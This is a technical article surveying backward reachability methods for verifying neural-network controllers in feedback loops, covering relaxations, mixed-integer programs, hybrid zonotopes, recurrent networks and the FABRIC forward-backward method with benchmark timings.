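In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) point out two obstacles to inverting a network. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so the set of inputs that produce a given output can be unbounded. Weighted sums also lose information. If a layer computes only $x_1 + x_2$, every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ produces an output of 1.

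The set of inputs may also consist of a great many separate pieces. For example, applying the folding function $2|x| - 1$ twenty times maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto itself, so the forward image is a single interval, but the inputs with outputs above 0.9 form more than half a million separate intervals.

A feedback loop can have the same problems. If the controller is $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and the process is $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, every state from 1 upward moves to exactly 1. With an obstacle from 1 to 1.2, the backward set contains all of these states, so it has no upper bound.

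Programs therefore search only within a bounded domain $D$ and keep the network in its forward form, looking for states $x$ in $D$ whose control input $u = N(x)$ leads into the target. Rober and colleagues note that without this bound, the backward set may include positions from which only an unrealistically fast vehicle could reach the obstacle. But a proof then assumes that the system stays in $D$, since the search misses any trajectory that leaves $D$ and comes back.

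### Bounding a candidate region first

A program needs a small region of inputs to relax a network tightly. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) defines two sets: the states from which some permitted control leads to the target, and the states from which the network's control does. The first set depends only on the control limits, so a program can compute it without the network. The 2021 paper under-approximates the second set, which helps with goals but not with safety. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) relaxes the network over the first set to over-approximate the second.

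Consider the loop

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k), \qquad |u_k| \le 2,$$

with an unsafe region from 0.5 to 1.

1. Ignore the network. A control of at most 2 can lead into the unsafe region only from states between −1.5 and 3.
2. Relax the ReLU over this range, which gives $x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (2x+3)/3$. The next state then lies between $\tfrac23 x - 0.5$ and $0.5x$.
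3. Find the states for which this range overlaps the unsafe region. They satisfy $0.5x \ge 0.5$ and $\tfrac23 x - 0.5 \le 1$, so they lie between 1 and 2.25.

The true set runs from 1 to 2. Repeating the second step over the range from 1 to 2.25 gives exactly this set, because the ReLU is always on there and so the relaxation is exact. Michael Everett, Rudy Bunel and Shayegan Omidshafiei introduced this repetition for linear processes in 2023 and called it DRIP.

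In more dimensions, step 3 takes two linear programs for each state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. Rober and colleagues also split the candidate region into parts, which tightens the relaxation but multiplies the number of linear programs. Four variables, ten parts and five time steps require up to 400. To choose the splits, they simulate random points and draw a box around those that reach the target. Any valid answer must contain this box, so splitting inside it can't help. They split the part farthest from the box instead.

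Working backward can avoid some false alarms. Suppose a robot passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward tool that stores one convex set per step has to include the space between the two groups of trajectories, where the obstacle is, so it raises a false alarm. The backward sets may not intersect the initial set, as in Rober and colleagues' example. A forward tool could also avoid this alarm by splitting the initial set.

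### Keeping the on/off choices

Linear relaxation discards the information about which units are on. A mixed-integer program keeps it by using a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU, then minimizes and maximizes each state variable over the states that lead into the target. Rober and colleagues use this encoding for nonlinear systems, enclosing the nonlinear functions between piecewise-linear bounds. The network adds no error, so the remaining error comes from these bounds and from enclosing the resulting set of states in a box.

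As in forward analysis, putting several steps into one problem avoids the intermediate boxes, but the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with every step.

A *hybrid zonotope* keeps the choices inside the set itself, so no box is needed. Like a zonotope, it has a centre $c$ and generators, but some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, and all of them must satisfy a list of linear equations:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j \ :\ -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1,\ \ \beta_j \in \{-1, 1\},\ \ A\alpha + B\beta = b \,\Big\}.$$

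Each choice of the binary coefficients $\beta_j$ gives a bounded polyhedron, possibly empty. One formula with $n$ of these coefficients can therefore describe a union of up to $2^n$ polyhedra.

For a ReLU with input $z$ between −1 and 1 and output $t$, we can write

$$z = \frac{\alpha_2 - \alpha_1}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{1 + \alpha_2}{2}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_3 + \beta = -1, \qquad \alpha_2 + \alpha_4 - \beta = -1.$$

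If $\beta = 1$, the first equation with $\beta$ requires $\alpha_1 = -1$, so $z = t$ and the unit is on. If $\beta = -1$, the last equation requires $\alpha_2 = -1$, so $t = 0$ while $z$ lies between −1 and 0, and the unit is off. The coefficients $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ serve only as slack variables.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, link such descriptions layer by layer into one hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs $(x, N(x))$. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) constructs such a set for a network with 40 ReLUs. To go backward through a linear process, Zhang and colleagues add equations that place the next state in the target and keep only the $x$ part. The resulting set is exact, and its description grows only linearly with the number of units and steps.

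In one test, a network with 12 units imitates a pendulum's motion. Five steps backward require 60 binary coefficients. These have more than $10^{18}$ possible combinations, but only 31 satisfy the equations, so the backward set is a union of 31 polygons. Zhang and colleagues computed the sets for 50 steps in 0.9 seconds, while an earlier method that traces activation patterns took 70 seconds.

The method is fast partly because it postpones the hard computation. It builds each backward set just by arranging matrices, but checking whether the set overlaps the initial set requires solving a mixed-integer program. In the other test, where a controller steers an object with a position and a velocity, the program computed five backward sets in 0.007 seconds but took 0.56 seconds to check them. The last check had 85 binary variables. The exact sets proved the system safe for five steps, while the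 two linear-relaxation methods from the 2022 paper raised a false alarm on the same problem.

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends the method to nonlinear processes and other kinds of units, where it computes over-approximations and then refines them.

### Networks with a memory

A *recurrent* network keeps internal values from one step to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, March 2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to loops in which one recurrent network models the process and another controls it.

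Zhang and Xu compute, for each time $t$, the set of pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of an initial state and the state it leads to. Restricting $x_1$ to the initial set gives the forward set, and restricting $x_t$ to the target gives the backward set. Repeating a one-step backward calculation wouldn't work, because the network's memory at an intermediate step differs from its memory at the start. They assume that the memory is empty at the start, so their proofs cover only a controller that has just been switched on.

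To keep the checks manageable, the user can limit the number of binary coefficients. The program then describes the most important units exactly and relaxes the others to triangles. It measures a unit's importance by the area of its triangle, which is $-lu/2$ if the unit's input lies between $l$ and $u$. A unit with inputs from −1 to 1 scores 0.5, while one with inputs from −0.1 to 3 scores 0.15, so the program would relax the second unit first. This ranking is a rule of thumb, but the result contains the true set even if the ranking is poor.

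The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables, and the networks have 4 and 8 memory units. Up to nine units are unstable over five steps, so nine binary coefficients give the exact forward sets, while two give larger sets. Zhang and Xu then choose a small unsafe region and compute all the initial states that lead into it at the fifth step, along with the trajectories from those states. The example shows that the construction works, but it is small, and they report no running times for it.

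Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for safety proofs. The initial set is usually much smaller than the domain $D$, so fewer units are unstable on it. When a proof fails, they recommend using the backward sets to find which initial states are responsible.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC, the method in Akinwande and colleagues' March paper, divides a run of $T$ steps into $F$ forward and $B$ backward steps. To prove safety, it checks that none of the forward sets intersects the unsafe set, and that the last one contains no states that may become unsafe within $B$ further steps. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside an under-approximation of the states that must be in the goal $B$ steps later.

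For the may-enter sets, Akinwande and colleagues used mixed-integer programs to extend DRIP to nonlinear processes. They compared it with Rober and colleagues' mixed-integer method over five backward steps. For a vehicle with four state variables and a medium-sized network, the extended DRIP took 125 seconds instead of 4,981 and produced a box about 40 times smaller.

For a rotating rigid body with six variables, the new method's box was almost 3,000 times smaller. The older method's box filled about 63 percent of the domain, so it ruled out little, while the new one filled about 0.02 percent. Part of this gap comes from the limit of 900 seconds per optimisation, which the older method often reached, leaving its boxes valid but looser than they would have been with more time. The older method also used a coarser approximation of the rigid body's motion.

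The must-enter sets are harder to compute. FABRIC looks for a smaller box inside the over-approximation and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it leads into the goal. In the halving example, if the goal is the interval from −1 to 1, the may-enter set runs from −2.5 to 2.5. Scaling that interval by 0.6 gives −1.5 to 1.5. From there the next state is at most $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$ away from zero, so every state in the smaller interval leads into the goal.

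Shrinking towards the centre is one of three ways FABRIC proposes a box. The other two start by testing sample points. One then looks for a large box inside the convex hull of the points that succeed, and the other looks for a large box that contains none of the points that fail. A bad sample can waste time but can't make the proof unsound, because FABRIC accepts a box only after the forward check.

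The boxes it finds are small. For the rigid body, the best box for the medium network has a volume of 0.0007, compared with 1 for the goal, and took about an hour and a half to compute. Nobody knows how much larger the true set is. The team also reimplemented BURNS, an earlier method by Chelsea Sidrane and Jana Tumova. It found larger sets for a cart with a rotating weight, but no sets with nonzero volume for the vehicle or the rigid body.

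The table compares FABRIC with the team's own forward method for the medium-sized networks. Times are in seconds.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both proofs | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Vehicle driving to a goal | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Rotating rigid body | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

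A single forward run can prove both safety and arrival at the goal, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC is still clearly faster on the vehicle, and the gap widens with the largest vehicle network, where FABRIC takes 793 seconds and forward analysis takes 2,928. On the cart, forward analysis takes only a couple of seconds, so the backward steps take more time than they save. On the rigid body, FABRIC is faster only if the user needs the safety proof alone. The two FABRIC runs could share their forward steps, but FABRIC would still be slower for both proofs on the rigid body, because the goal proof alone takes longer than the complete forward analysis.

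For the vehicle, FABRIC replaces only three of the fifty forward steps, so the forward method probably spends most of its time on the final steps. FABRIC puts up to ten forward steps into one optimisation problem, and the backward steps shorten the last of these problems to seven. The combination should therefore help most when the last few forward steps take disproportionately long to compute. The team chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand for each system and left automating that choice to future work.

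The forward method in this comparison isn't the fastest available. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified a similar vehicle in about ten seconds or less. The networks, requirements and computers differed, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that FABRIC is faster than forward analysis in general. FABRIC checks the state only every 0.2 seconds, while those three tools also enclose the motion between steps. At its initial speed of 1.5, the vehicle moves 0.3 units per step, so it could cut across a corner of the 0.4-unit-wide unsafe square between checks.

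The published description of the vehicle is also inconsistent, since it gives initial speeds from 1.5 to 1.51 but limits the domain to speeds between −1 and 1. This may be a misprint. If the experiments did use that domain, the backward sets would leave out every faster state, and the safety proof would hold only if the vehicle had slowed to 1 or less by the time the backward steps begin.
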